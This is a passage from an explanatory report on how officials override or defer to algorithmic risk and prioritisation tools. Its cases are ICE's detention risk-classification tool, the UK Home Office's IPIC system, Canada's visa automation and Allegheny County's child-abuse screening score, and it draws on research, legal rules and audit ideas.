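| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | – |

Supervisors detained many more people without bond than the tool recommended. They also released many more, probably in large part from the 20% of cases that the tool had left to them.

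### Fitting the tool to its users

The most common reason for overrides in early 2013 was a mistake in the tool. The law requires detention for people in expedited removal, a fast procedure in which an officer can order deportation without a hearing. The tool was recommending bond for these people anyway, and supervisors were changing the recommendation to detention without bond. Between February and August 2013, the government changed the tool to recommend detention in all such cases. The overrides had exposed the error, and after the change supervisors no longer had to correct it in each new case.

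The second most common reason was drink- or drug-driving. In about 30% of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors overrode the tool and refused a bond it had recommended. This disagreement was largely about local policy. Some field offices automatically detained everyone in such cases, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Headquarters planned to check whether the tool's scores matched ICE policy and to change them if they did not.

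The larger revision came in January 2014. According to a memo to field offices, the changes would "strengthen alignment" with ICE's priorities and with the decisions users were making, and would reduce overrides. Headquarters lowered the highest score that counted as a low public safety risk from 4 to 3, and the highest medium score from 11 to 8. It raised most drug possession offences from low to moderate severity. People with a high public safety risk and a medium or high flight risk no longer got a bond recommendation.

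Some changes made release more likely. Headquarters reduced the points for petty theft and illegal re-entry, gave more weight to family ties, and set the tool to recommend release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. According to Evans and Koulish, headquarters aimed to reduce overrides by having the tool recommend detention for more people with criminal records and release for more people with community ties and no record.

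Suppose ICE arrests a woman for driving without a licence, and she has one conviction for the same offence from two years earlier. She has been in the country since 2005 and has a lawyer. She has lived for years at one address with her family, including a child who is a US citizen. The published rules would have scored her as follows:

| Rules introduced | Public safety | Flight risk | Recommendation |
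|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 points, low | −5 points, low | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 points, medium | −10 points, low | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 | 0 points, low | −3 points, low | Release |

In 2013, supervisors who wanted to detain some people the tool rated as low risks had to override it and write down why. A year later, they could detain the same people without doing either, because the threshold had moved in response to supervisors detaining people with low risk ratings. The released documents contain no evidence that such people had absconded or committed crimes after release.

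The February 2015 revision stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, which helped some people. But it also gave 14 flight-risk points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014, enough to make most people in that group high flight risks whatever their family ties. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, see this revision as a further concession to punitive officers. However, its stated purpose was to match the enforcement priorities that President Obama had announced in November 2014, so the link to overrides is weaker than for the 2014 changes.

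### Measuring punitive bias

Koulish and Calvo examined 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, a period in which ICE used 19 versions of the tool, many of them almost identical. They counted how often officers and supervisors dissented, meaning that they objected to the tool's recommendation. An officer who simply distrusted the tool might object equally often whatever the person's risk level. One who favoured detention would object more often when the tool rated someone a low risk. The researchers therefore began with this difference:

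gap = dissent rate in low-risk cases − dissent rate in high-risk cases

Dissent rates can differ between low-risk and high-risk cases without any bias. Suppose office A objects to 40% of recommendations and office B to 10%, regardless of risk. If office A handles 80% of the low-risk cases and 20% of the high-risk ones, and office B handles the rest, the combined dissent rates are 34% for low-risk cases and 16% for high-risk cases. The gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely from how the cases were divided between the offices.

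Koulish and Calvo used a statistical method called decomposition to separate out such effects. It estimates how much of the gap comes from measured differences between the cases, such as the office, its caseload and the person's flight risk. They call the rest of the gap punitive bias. The table compares version 2.3, in use around the 2012 election and through the following year, with version 6.3, in use before the 2016 election. In the table, risk means public safety risk.

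| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent in low-risk cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent in high-risk cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Part explained by measured differences | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Remainder, called punitive bias | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Dissent fell at both risk levels, but the remainder roughly doubled. A manager who tracked only the overall override rate would have thought that officers were coming to trust the tool. Officers objected to low-risk ratings less than twice as often as to high-risk ones in the earlier version, but 12 times as often in the later one.

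The wider gap does not necessarily mean that officers had become more punitive, because the measure counts objections without recording whether the officer wanted a harsher or a more lenient outcome. In 2013, the tool usually recommended bond for someone with a high public safety risk, so an officer could object by refusing bond. By 2015, it recommended detention without bond for everyone at that level, so officers who favoured detention no longer had reason to object. The fall from 17.8% to 1.7% is what one would expect if the tool had been changed to match officers' views of these cases.

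### Two elections and a union endorsement

Dissent also changed while the version number stayed the same. Under version 2.3, officers' dissent fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. Under version 6.3, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

Koulish and Calvo connect these shifts to politics. ICE agents had sued the Obama administration over its immigration policies in 2012, and in the researchers' statistical models, punitive bias was higher closer to an election. The 2012 fall is weak evidence for this connection because it has more ordinary explanations. The researchers accept that officers may still have been getting used to the new tool. The government also corrected the mistake about expedited removal that year, which had been the largest source of overrides. If it made the correction without changing the version number, some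 of the fall came from a better recommendation.

The 2016 rise is harder to explain this way, because officers had been using version 6.3 for over a year. But caseloads also grew as the election approached, and the two trends were so closely correlated (0.85) that the model may not separate them reliably.

On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers objected to 43.5% of low-risk ratings the next day and 53.1% the day after, compared with an average of 26% over the surrounding 44 days. Caseloads don't usually change enough in two days to produce such a jump. But the paper's own model gives an average of only 7.4% for low-risk cases in the same weeks, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the 26% figure. The timing suggests that politics affected some decisions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

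### What officers knew and the tool did not

Some officers may have objected because they had relevant information that the tool didn't use. Its designers acknowledged that it left out threats to national security, the length of a person's lawful residence, arrival as a child, conditions in the home country and eligibility for visas available to crime and trafficking victims. It also gave no points for a restraining order without a related criminal charge, though under the instructions officers had to mention such an order to the supervisor. Koulish and Calvo's data did not include this kind of information, so any effect it had would be part of their remainder.

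Facts missing from the tool explain some overrides, which may well have improved decisions, but not the overall pattern. Most of these facts are reasons to release someone, so if they were behind most of the dissent, officers should have objected mainly when the tool recommended detention. Instead, dissent was concentrated on low-risk ratings. Missing facts also don't explain why dissent doubled in the two days after a union endorsement, since officers would not suddenly have learned twice as many relevant facts.

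ICE required a written justification for each override, and these could have helped to settle the matter. Koulish and Calvo counted the objections but did not classify the reasons for them. Sorting a sample into legal errors, missing facts, local policy and plain disagreement would have shown headquarters which overrides justified a change in the scoring.

Overrides also can't reveal a tool's mistakes when those mistakes suit the officers using it. Evans and Koulish found that the tool treated violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not made it one. They think the mistake may have led ICE to detain thousands of people without bond. Supervisors' overrides had exposed the opposite mistake, about expedited removal, within months, but this one came to light only when outsiders obtained the tool's rules.

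### What a falling override rate can hide

Headquarters could also reduce overrides without changing any decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, supervisors override 250 recommendations, or 25%. Headquarters then moves 150 of those disputed cases, including that of the woman arrested for driving without a licence, into the "supervisor to determine" category. Supervisors make the same decisions, but the records now show 100 overrides, or 10%.

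ICE's override rate therefore fell for several reasons, and only some were improvements. The tool stopped making a legal error and officers became familiar with it, but headquarters also relabelled some low risks as medium and withdrew recommendations that supervisors disliked. The January 2014 memo is good evidence that the tool was changed to suit its users' preferences, because it lists fewer overrides as a goal, but it does not show how much of the fall came from those changes.

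It was hard to tell whether supervisors or the tool had judged better, because ICE never saw how the people it detained would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. Differences between field offices could have partly solved this. Some offices let people with a drink-driving charge leave on bond, while others detained them all. ICE could have checked how many of those on bond missed a hearing or committed another offence, and used that figure to judge the stricter offices' policy. The comparison would have been fair only if the offices dealt with similar people.

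### Removing the option to release

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations because of policy, not officers' overrides. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it made the change to align the tool with an executive order by President Trump, according to the ABA Journal. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their cases continued.

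Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after that date. The executive order was already in force by then, so a sudden change on that day is more likely to come from the software than from the general change in policy. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

Officers disagreed with the tool slightly more often than before. But when an officer decided to release someone against the tool's recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule the officer, which strengthened the new default.

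On the same day, ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and altered the flight-risk scores, after which the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman could not separate the effects of these changes, so the missing "release" option may account for only part of the halving of releases.

The removal of bond recommendations two years earlier was followed by a sharper change in New York. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, a statement for a federal lawsuit, gives yearly figures for ICE's New York City field office. In 2013 and 2014, the office allowed bond in 1,671 of 9,079 cases, or 18%. The tool last recommended bond there on 13 February 2015. From 2016 to September 2019, the office allowed bond in seven of 9,428 cases, although supervisors could still set one. A change in the kinds of people ICE arrested is very unlikely to explain a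 drop this large, but a separate instruction from managers could.

### When a default steers people

These results support the idea that whoever sets the default can steer officers who remain formally free to decide otherwise. But the tool's earlier history shows a limit to this influence. Officials in the Obama administration had intended the tool to "nudge" officers towards less detention, by making release easier to choose without forbidding detention, but it did not work well. Before June 2017, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges follow detention recommendations so consistently.

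New York's figures for people with both a low flight risk and a low public safety risk show the same limit:

| Period | People assessed | Tool recommended release | ICE released | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 116 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 66 |
| 2018 to September 2019 | 233 | 0 | 7 | 225 |

The tool recommended release for 148 such people in the first five months of 2017, and the office released at most 31 of them. New York supervisors were already rejecting most of these recommendations before ICE removed the option, so a reader relying on the yearly figures alone would overestimate the effect of the software.

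After the change, the tool did not recommend detention for most of these people either. In 2018 and 2019, it left the decision on 206 of the 233 to a supervisor, who could have released them without overriding anything. ICE still detained 225 of the 233 without bond. The tool's default can't explain those decisions, since the tool made no recommendation in most of them. Supervisors may have feared the consequences if someone they released later committed a crime, or they may have understood what their managers wanted.

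A default seems to have the most influence when it recommends what an organisation already favours. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to supervisors, which may be why the recommendation to detain influenced them so much. An agency that wanted its officers to be less inclined to detain would probably have to change what it rewards and punishes as well as the tool.

### The tool since 2019

Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, report that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level. As of early December 2026, ICE does not appear to have published the tool's current scoring or said whether it has restored the recommendations for bond and release.

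The tool may now matter less, because ICE says it has less discretion over detention. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* records guidance from July 2025 on ICE's power to detain people it classes as applicants for admission. Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the administration's "mandatory detention" policy, and that the Supreme Court may soon make the final ruling. If the policy survives, a risk score will make little difference to the people it covers, since ICE's reading of the law would require detaining even those at the lowest risk.

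## Immigration caseworkers who accept or reject a tool's recommendations

ICE supervisors had to explain in writing why they departed from the risk tool's recommendation, but not why they followed it. The UK Home Office built a similar imbalance into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which migrants its enforcement staff should deal with next and what action to consider. Caseworkers have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Privacy International, a campaign group, argues that this pushes them to accept. The Home Office says it encourages caseworkers to reject any recommendation they think inappropriate, but it does not appear to have published how often they reject one.

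### What IPIC recommends

The Home Office first piloted IPIC in 2016 and began using it live in October 2018. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from training manuals that Privacy International requested in October 2023 and received, partly blacked out, a year later. The fullest account of the manuals is in Privacy International's complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*.

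IPIC uses "business rules" rather than learning from data. Each rule includes or excludes people according to set conditions. A hypothetical rule might include everyone who has lost an appeal and holds a valid passport, but exclude anyone with a pending asylum claim. The tool applies the rule to as many records as possible and lists the matches in order of priority. Its data include nationality, gender, addresses, criminal records, past detention, markers of poor health or vulnerability, and information from electronic tags.

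Different teams use different rules. Some help staff prepare removals, trace people who have absconded, or deal with EU citizens whom the Home Office refused permission to stay after Brexit. Others identify people who could report to the Home Office digitally instead of visiting a reporting centre. One set identifies cases to share with other public bodies, which may then charge someone for healthcare or stop a benefit. The tool's possible recommendations have also included detaining people when they report at a centre.

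The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take forward, never whether to grant an application or bail, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). Privacy International accepts that this may be strictly true, but argues that a recommendation to consider someone for detention is closely connected to the decision to detain them.

### From the queue to a decision

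Before a caseworker sees any recommendations, someone with "manager" access (who need not be senior) sets up a working group for one type of action. In the removals version, the caseworker then works through these steps:

1. Call up the next case. A "get next" function sets the order, using filters such as age, nationality, reporting date and location.
2. Look through the tabs on the person's details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, potential for harm, family and vulnerability.
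3. Check the person's records in the Home Office's main casework systems.
4. Accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

The choices lead to different amounts of explanation and follow-up:

| | Accept | Reject | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason required | No | Yes, from a menu | Yes, from a menu |
| Next task | Add the action to the main casework system | Update other records so that IPIC does not recommend it again | Resolve the query, then accept or reject |
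| Time to change the choice | 5 days | 20 days | Until the caseworker accepts or rejects |

Holding a case is meant to be temporary, for example while the caseworker asks a manager for advice.

Step 3 matters most for catching errors, because IPIC may be working from an incomplete record. But the instructions for this check vary between teams. The Home Office tells staff who prepare removals or trace absconders to look at the main casework systems as well as IPIC. In its digital reporting manual, it tells staff to check the person's details and accept only appropriate recommendations. In its manual for refused EU citizens, it does not tell staff to check other records before making their first choice, only before changing it.

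### The price of a rejection

Privacy International uses the term "design nudges" for features that make rejecting a tool's recommendation more work than accepting it. In *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), it asks what would stop officials with a backlog from accepting such a tool's recommendations without much thought.

Rejecting a recommendation may take little extra work. The menu includes "reason not listed", and the box for further explanation is optional, so a caseworker can give a reason in seconds. Updating other records probably takes longer. But accepting a recommendation for digital reporting also creates work, because staff then have to set the person up on that system. If the same caseworker has to do this, rejecting the recommendation could be quicker. Workload could therefore encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations in some teams and reject them in others.

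Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a tool. In the online experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right number as well as mark an error. Suppose IPIC makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and caseworkers would reject 70 of the wrong ones and no others if rejecting took no extra effort. If having to give a reason deters them from rejecting ten of those 70, they accept 40 wrong recommendations instead of 30. Wrong acceptances rise by a third, but the overall acceptance rate rises only from 93% to 94%.

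Privacy International also objects that caseworkers have four times as long to reverse a rejection as an acceptance. A wrong acceptance can start enforcement against someone the Home Office should have left alone, while a wrong rejection is more likely to delay a case, so there is reason to give acceptances at least as much time. The Home Office may want acceptances to become final sooner so that staff can act on them. It answers that accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action by itself. If so, staff would have a further chance to notice a mistake when they enter the action in the main system.

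Acceptances are also hard to review without a recorded reason. A caseworker may accept one recommendation after reading the file for ten minutes and another after ten seconds, and the recorded choice would be the same. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of affected migrants say that the Home Office uses IPIC in cases involving people in detention, and that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Missing reasons are to be expected from the tool's design, so they don't show that those officials failed to check.

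The Home Office could require caseworkers to select a short reason whenever they accept or reject a recommendation, but those in a hurry might select the same reason each time. It could instead ask them to explain a random tenth of their acceptances more fully. If caseworkers learned which cases had been chosen only after accepting the recommendations, they would have a reason to check every case.

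### How a rejection can change the rules

The Home Office tells caseworkers that it collects the reasons they must give for rejections to help find problems in the business rules and the data. These reasons could therefore be used to improve IPIC, although no model is retrained. Staff would have to change the rules by hand, as with the ICE tool.

Suppose IPIC recommends a man for removal because his record shows no pending claim. The caseworker checks another system, finds that he applied for asylum the previous week, and rejects the recommendation. Updating his record should stop IPIC from repeating the recommendation. If 40 caseworkers reject recommendations for the same reason in a month, the team can look for the cause. The rule may not check for recent claims, or claims may take ten days to reach the data that IPIC uses. If all 40 caseworkers select "reason not listed" and leave the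 box empty, the team learns only that something is wrong.

As with the names missing from the planning tool's list, caseworkers may never notice someone IPIC wrongly left out, such as a person who would have benefited from digital reporting. Caseworkers give no reason when they accept a recommendation, so the people who write the rules can't tell which conditions caseworkers found convincing.

Whether staff can correct a wrong record may also matter more than why it is wrong. When Helios, a separate Home Office system for border control, went live in October 2024, users could no longer amend records themselves and had no dedicated way to report inaccurate ones. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that had handled them under the old system but could not change records in the new one, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings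 at UK border* (2026). The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. Because of inaccurate records, border officers wrongly held people for extra checks. The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026.

The ICO's findings are not about IPIC, whose caseworkers can update the main records. But IPIC's recommendations also depend on those records, so a caseworker who rejects a recommendation without correcting the error behind it protects the person only temporarily.

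### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC is not trained, makes no decisions and has no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that a person reviews every recommendation before the department makes a decision affecting an irregular migrant.

Privacy International agrees that IPIC is not a machine-learning system. IPIC therefore can't learn prejudice from old cases the way Amsterdam's welfare model could. But people can still write unfair rules or choose filters that direct more attention to some groups. The Home Office's equality assessment describes using the filters to find people suitable for charter flights, which usually go to particular countries.

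Suppose 1,000 people meet the conditions of a rule, 200 of them from one country, and caseworkers have time for 200 cases. If a manager filters for that nationality, caseworkers review only those 200. Even if they judge each case fairly, they can't correct the manager's decision to postpone the other 800. A flight to that country may justify the decision, but caseworkers can't test that by accepting or rejecting recommendations.

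Having no targets is a safeguard, since a caseworker with a target of accepting 95% of recommendations would have a reason to overlook mistakes. But managers can still produce reports of all activity in IPIC for the past week, month or six months. The Home Office also says it uses the data to improve workflow and inform policy. Caseworkers may still feel pressure to clear the queue, and those reports could help show whether this changes their choices.

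The Home Office also said that the tool involves no profiling, a legal term for automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. According to Privacy International, the department accepted in its March 2023 data protection assessment that IPIC does involve profiling. The ICO accepted the Home Office's statement in 2024 when ruling on whether the department could keep parts of the manuals secret, but it did not decide whether IPIC complied with data protection law.

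The argument for secrecy was that migrants could use details of the rules to make themselves a low priority. Privacy International replies that knowing what the tool recommends would not tell people how it reaches a recommendation. This is a convincing argument for publishing the types of action IPIC can recommend, but a less convincing one for publishing the exact conditions in a rule. The Home Office could publish how many recommendations caseworkers accept and reject for each type of action without disclosing any conditions.

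The Home Office says IPIC saves staff from searching for the next case, but does not appear to have published a measurement of the time saved. From November 2022, a related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld device. Caseworkers had to enter some of the data by hand. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was not enough evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes the date, citing a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation.

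### Where the complaint stands

In August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. Computer Weekly reported the complaint under the headline *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, but the article contains no confirmation from the ICO that it had opened an investigation.

The ICO does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026, and Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. In August 2026, the ICO said it lacked the resources to deal with unprecedented demand (Civil Service World, *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds*, 2026). This may have contributed to the delay, but the ICO has not said so. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the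 campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the AI tools that the Home Office is testing or using.

An earlier complaint by Privacy International led the ICO to issue a formal notice against the Home Office over GPS tagging. The ICO found that the department had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking would be. The complaint about IPIC is harder to settle because part of it depends on how carefully caseworkers review recommendations, which can't be determined from the manuals.

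### Canada's random files

Canada's immigration department uses automation to speed up approvals of visitor visas. It began with online applications from China and India in 2018 and later added other countries. According to the department's published impact assessment, the system sorts applications using rules based partly on officers' past decisions.

For routine applications, the system can automatically find that the person meets the eligibility requirements, such as having enough money for the trip. An officer then checks for reasons to refuse entry, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers assess all other applications in the usual way. The system does not refuse applications or recommend refusal, so an officer never has to overrule it to approve a visa.

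The department also sends officers a random selection of files that qualify for automatic approval, for ordinary review. Because the officers do not know which files these are, this is a stronger test than the State Department's check of its cables.

The department can use the share of these files that officers find ineligible to estimate how often officers would disagree with the system's other approvals, much as lawyers sample their unread documents. Some of the disagreements may be the officers' mistakes, which the department could check by giving a second officer the same files. If the two officers disagreed with each other about as often as they did with the system, the system's results would be less worrying.

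Random files may also affect how officers treat the ordinary queue. An officer who knows that the system approves easy applications may suspect that every file she receives has something wrong with it. She can no longer assume this if some of the files would have passed automatically. But if there are only a few such files, the assumption will usually be right, so including them helps only a little.

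The test does not show whether the system unfairly sends some groups to the slower queue. If officers used to approve applicants from one country more readily, rules based on their decisions may give that country's applicants a faster route. The department could check for this by comparing how often officers approve applicants from each country whom the system had not approved. If officers approved 95% of those from country A but only 60% of those from country B, the system might be sending too many straightforward applications from country A for manual review.

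Privacy International recounts that the UK Home Office agreed in 2020, under threat of litigation, to withdraw a visa-sorting algorithm that discriminated between nationalities.

The Home Office says it also checks IPIC once a year by examining a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. It has not said who does this, how many cases they examine or whether they know what IPIC recommended. To copy Canada's test, the Home Office could mix people IPIC had recommended for enforcement with similar people it had not, and ask caseworkers to assess them all without seeing IPIC's recommendations. If caseworkers chose enforcement for the recommended people much less often than they do when they can see the recommendation, the tool would be influencing their judgement.

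### What counts as human involvement

Privacy International argues that caseworkers' review of IPIC's recommendations may sometimes be so limited that the Home Office is making decisions by automation alone. It brought its complaint under the old Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people without human involvement.

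The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Home Office's conflicting statements about profiling are therefore directly relevant to how the new test would apply to IPIC.

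The Act also lets organisations use fully automated decisions more widely if they tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and allow them to ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive information, such as the health data that IPIC uses.

The extent of human involvement depends on which decision one examines. After IPIC makes a recommendation, a caseworker or another official decides whether to detain the person, perhaps with a full review of the case. But the tool and its filters largely determine whether that person is put ahead of hundreds of others for enforcement. A court or regulator would also have to decide whether being put first affects a person seriously enough to count as a significant decision.

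The EU's AI Act places duties on high-risk AI systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. It does not apply to the UK Home Office's use of IPIC, and its definition of AI may exclude simple rules written entirely by people. A tool like Canada's, which helps assess visa applications, would probably count as high-risk if an EU country used it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* explains that Article 14 requires human oversight to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. A reject button would satisfy only part of this requirement, because caseworkers can't make much use of it if they lack the time or information to recognise a bad recommendation.

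Under Article 15(4), if a system continues to learn after it enters use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A customs model that learns from its own inspections is one example of such a system.

A system can create a feedback loop even if it doesn't learn. IPIC's data include past detention. If a rule gave higher priority to people who had been detained before, a mistaken recommendation could lead to someone's detention, and the new record could then make IPIC recommend that person again. The Home Office has not disclosed whether any rule works like this. Article 15(4) would not cover such a loop, because the rule never changes.

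The EU planned to apply these requirements from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems used in areas such as migration. It has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### Whether professionals correct a biased tool

The EU rules assume that people can reduce the harm an AI system causes, including discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair.

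The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who used the fair system made less gender-biased decisions, but their own biases still affected the results. In interviews, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that the professionals needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

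The experiment did not involve immigration caseworkers, who have different training and can consult official records. But for them too, discrimination may be invisible in a single case. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of 100 qualified men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Each recommendation looks reasonable because everyone is qualified. If a manager accepts four-fifths of the recommendations for each group and never considers anyone else, 48 men and 32 women are selected. The manager has overridden the tool 20 times, but men are still one and a half times as likely as women to be selected.

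Someone who compares results across all the cases can see the difference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs. IPIC's managers already have reports covering up to six months of recommendations. If the Home Office broke those figures down by nationality and gender, and compared them with the figures for everyone who met each rule's conditions, it could look for patterns that a caseworker would not see in a single file.

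## Child protection workers and bail judges who override risk scores

The hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. But call workers at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often sent an investigator even when a software fault displayed risk scores that were too low. In a large US city, 90% of bail judges made less accurate decisions when they overrode an algorithm than the algorithm would have made alone. Before an agency trains a model on its officers' overrides, it needs to know which of these groups its officers resemble.

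### A score with missing history

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives nearly 15,000 reports a year of suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of every allegation of abuse. For most other reports, which usually concern neglect, a call worker recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its call workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns the county's records on a family into a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which used one model to predict whether someone would report the child again and another to predict whether the county would remove the child from home. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a child's removal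 score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report for investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The fault occurred because the database queries that fed the models sometimes returned zeros instead of the real figures. Suppose a neighbour reports that a toddler is often alone. The family has four earlier reports and a parent who has been in jail, but the query returns zero for both, so the tool displays a score of 9 instead of 16. The worker can still read about the earlier reports in the county's records.

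*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that call workers did not know about it. Researchers later recalculated the scores with the right figures, so they knew both the score each worker had seen and the correct one, which made the fault a natural experiment. If workers had followed only the displayed score, they would have treated all reports showing a 9 alike, whatever the correct score was. Running such a test on purpose would be unethical because it would mean showing workers false scores about real children.

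### How far workers departed from the wrong scores

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because the county later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

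De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at reports that the tool should have flagged. Workers investigated these at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

In a second paper with the same main title, the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the fault and found that the errors were not fully random, because the details of a case partly predicted them. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the scores of families with long histories the most, so reports with scores that were too low may have been riskier in ways that even the corrected score missed. The finding that workers did not blindly follow the display still holds, but how much they corrected for the errors is less certain.

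Workers may also have avoided the errors without noticing them, since someone who read the records and never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern. Workers did pay some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. But Cheng and Chouldechova's figures suggest that the displayed score had a weak influence. While the fault lasted, each extra point went with a rise of only about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, among otherwise similar reports about Black and white children. At that rate, a five-point error would shift the chance by about three percentage points. After the county repaired the fault, the rise per point grew to 1.9 percentage points, perhaps because workers trusted the score more, or because correct scores agreed more often with the records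 they were reading.

It is less clear how workers responded to scores that were too high. In the first study, workers investigated 57% of the reports that carried a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, which suggests some resistance to the mistaken flags. The second study counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag and hints at automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these families, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a flag, but not to ignore an ordinary score.

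### Early evidence on experience and race

The first findings on experience and race are early evidence from one county, mostly from the tool's first version. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought workers might have coped with the fault because they had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, who had handled many reports before the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who had started afterwards and 49 temporary workers. Among unflagged reports with the same displayed score, the investigation rate was 14 or 15 percentage points higher in all three groups when the score was too low, so experience made no clear difference to the correction.

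When the displayed score was 13, close to the average, junior workers were about six percentage points less likely than senior workers to call for an investigation of a similar report. They also followed the score slightly more closely. The study had no reliable measure of which children were in danger, so it can't show which group made better decisions.

Fogliato and colleagues compared investigation rates for reports about Black children with those for other reports. They also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the reports with the highest displayed scores.

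| Who decides | Reports with a Black child | Other reports | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |

The workers' discretion therefore produced a smaller gap than the score alone would have, but the tool did not narrow the gap that already existed.

A larger and more recent study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), found that the tool reduced racial disparities. It used nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by about three points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home. The earlier study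 was probably too imprecise to detect a three-point change. Two of the 2026 paper's three researchers lead a programme that develops such tools, so they have a stake in the result, though the paper has passed peer review.

The changes were largest among high-risk reports, most of which had the flag. The default may therefore have contributed more than the score to workers' consistency. A default can also spread an error, as the 41 mistaken flags suggest.

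### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies had to rely on a fault in the tool and the date it came into use. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties, from November 2020 to March 2022. In that county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and choose about 30% of reports.

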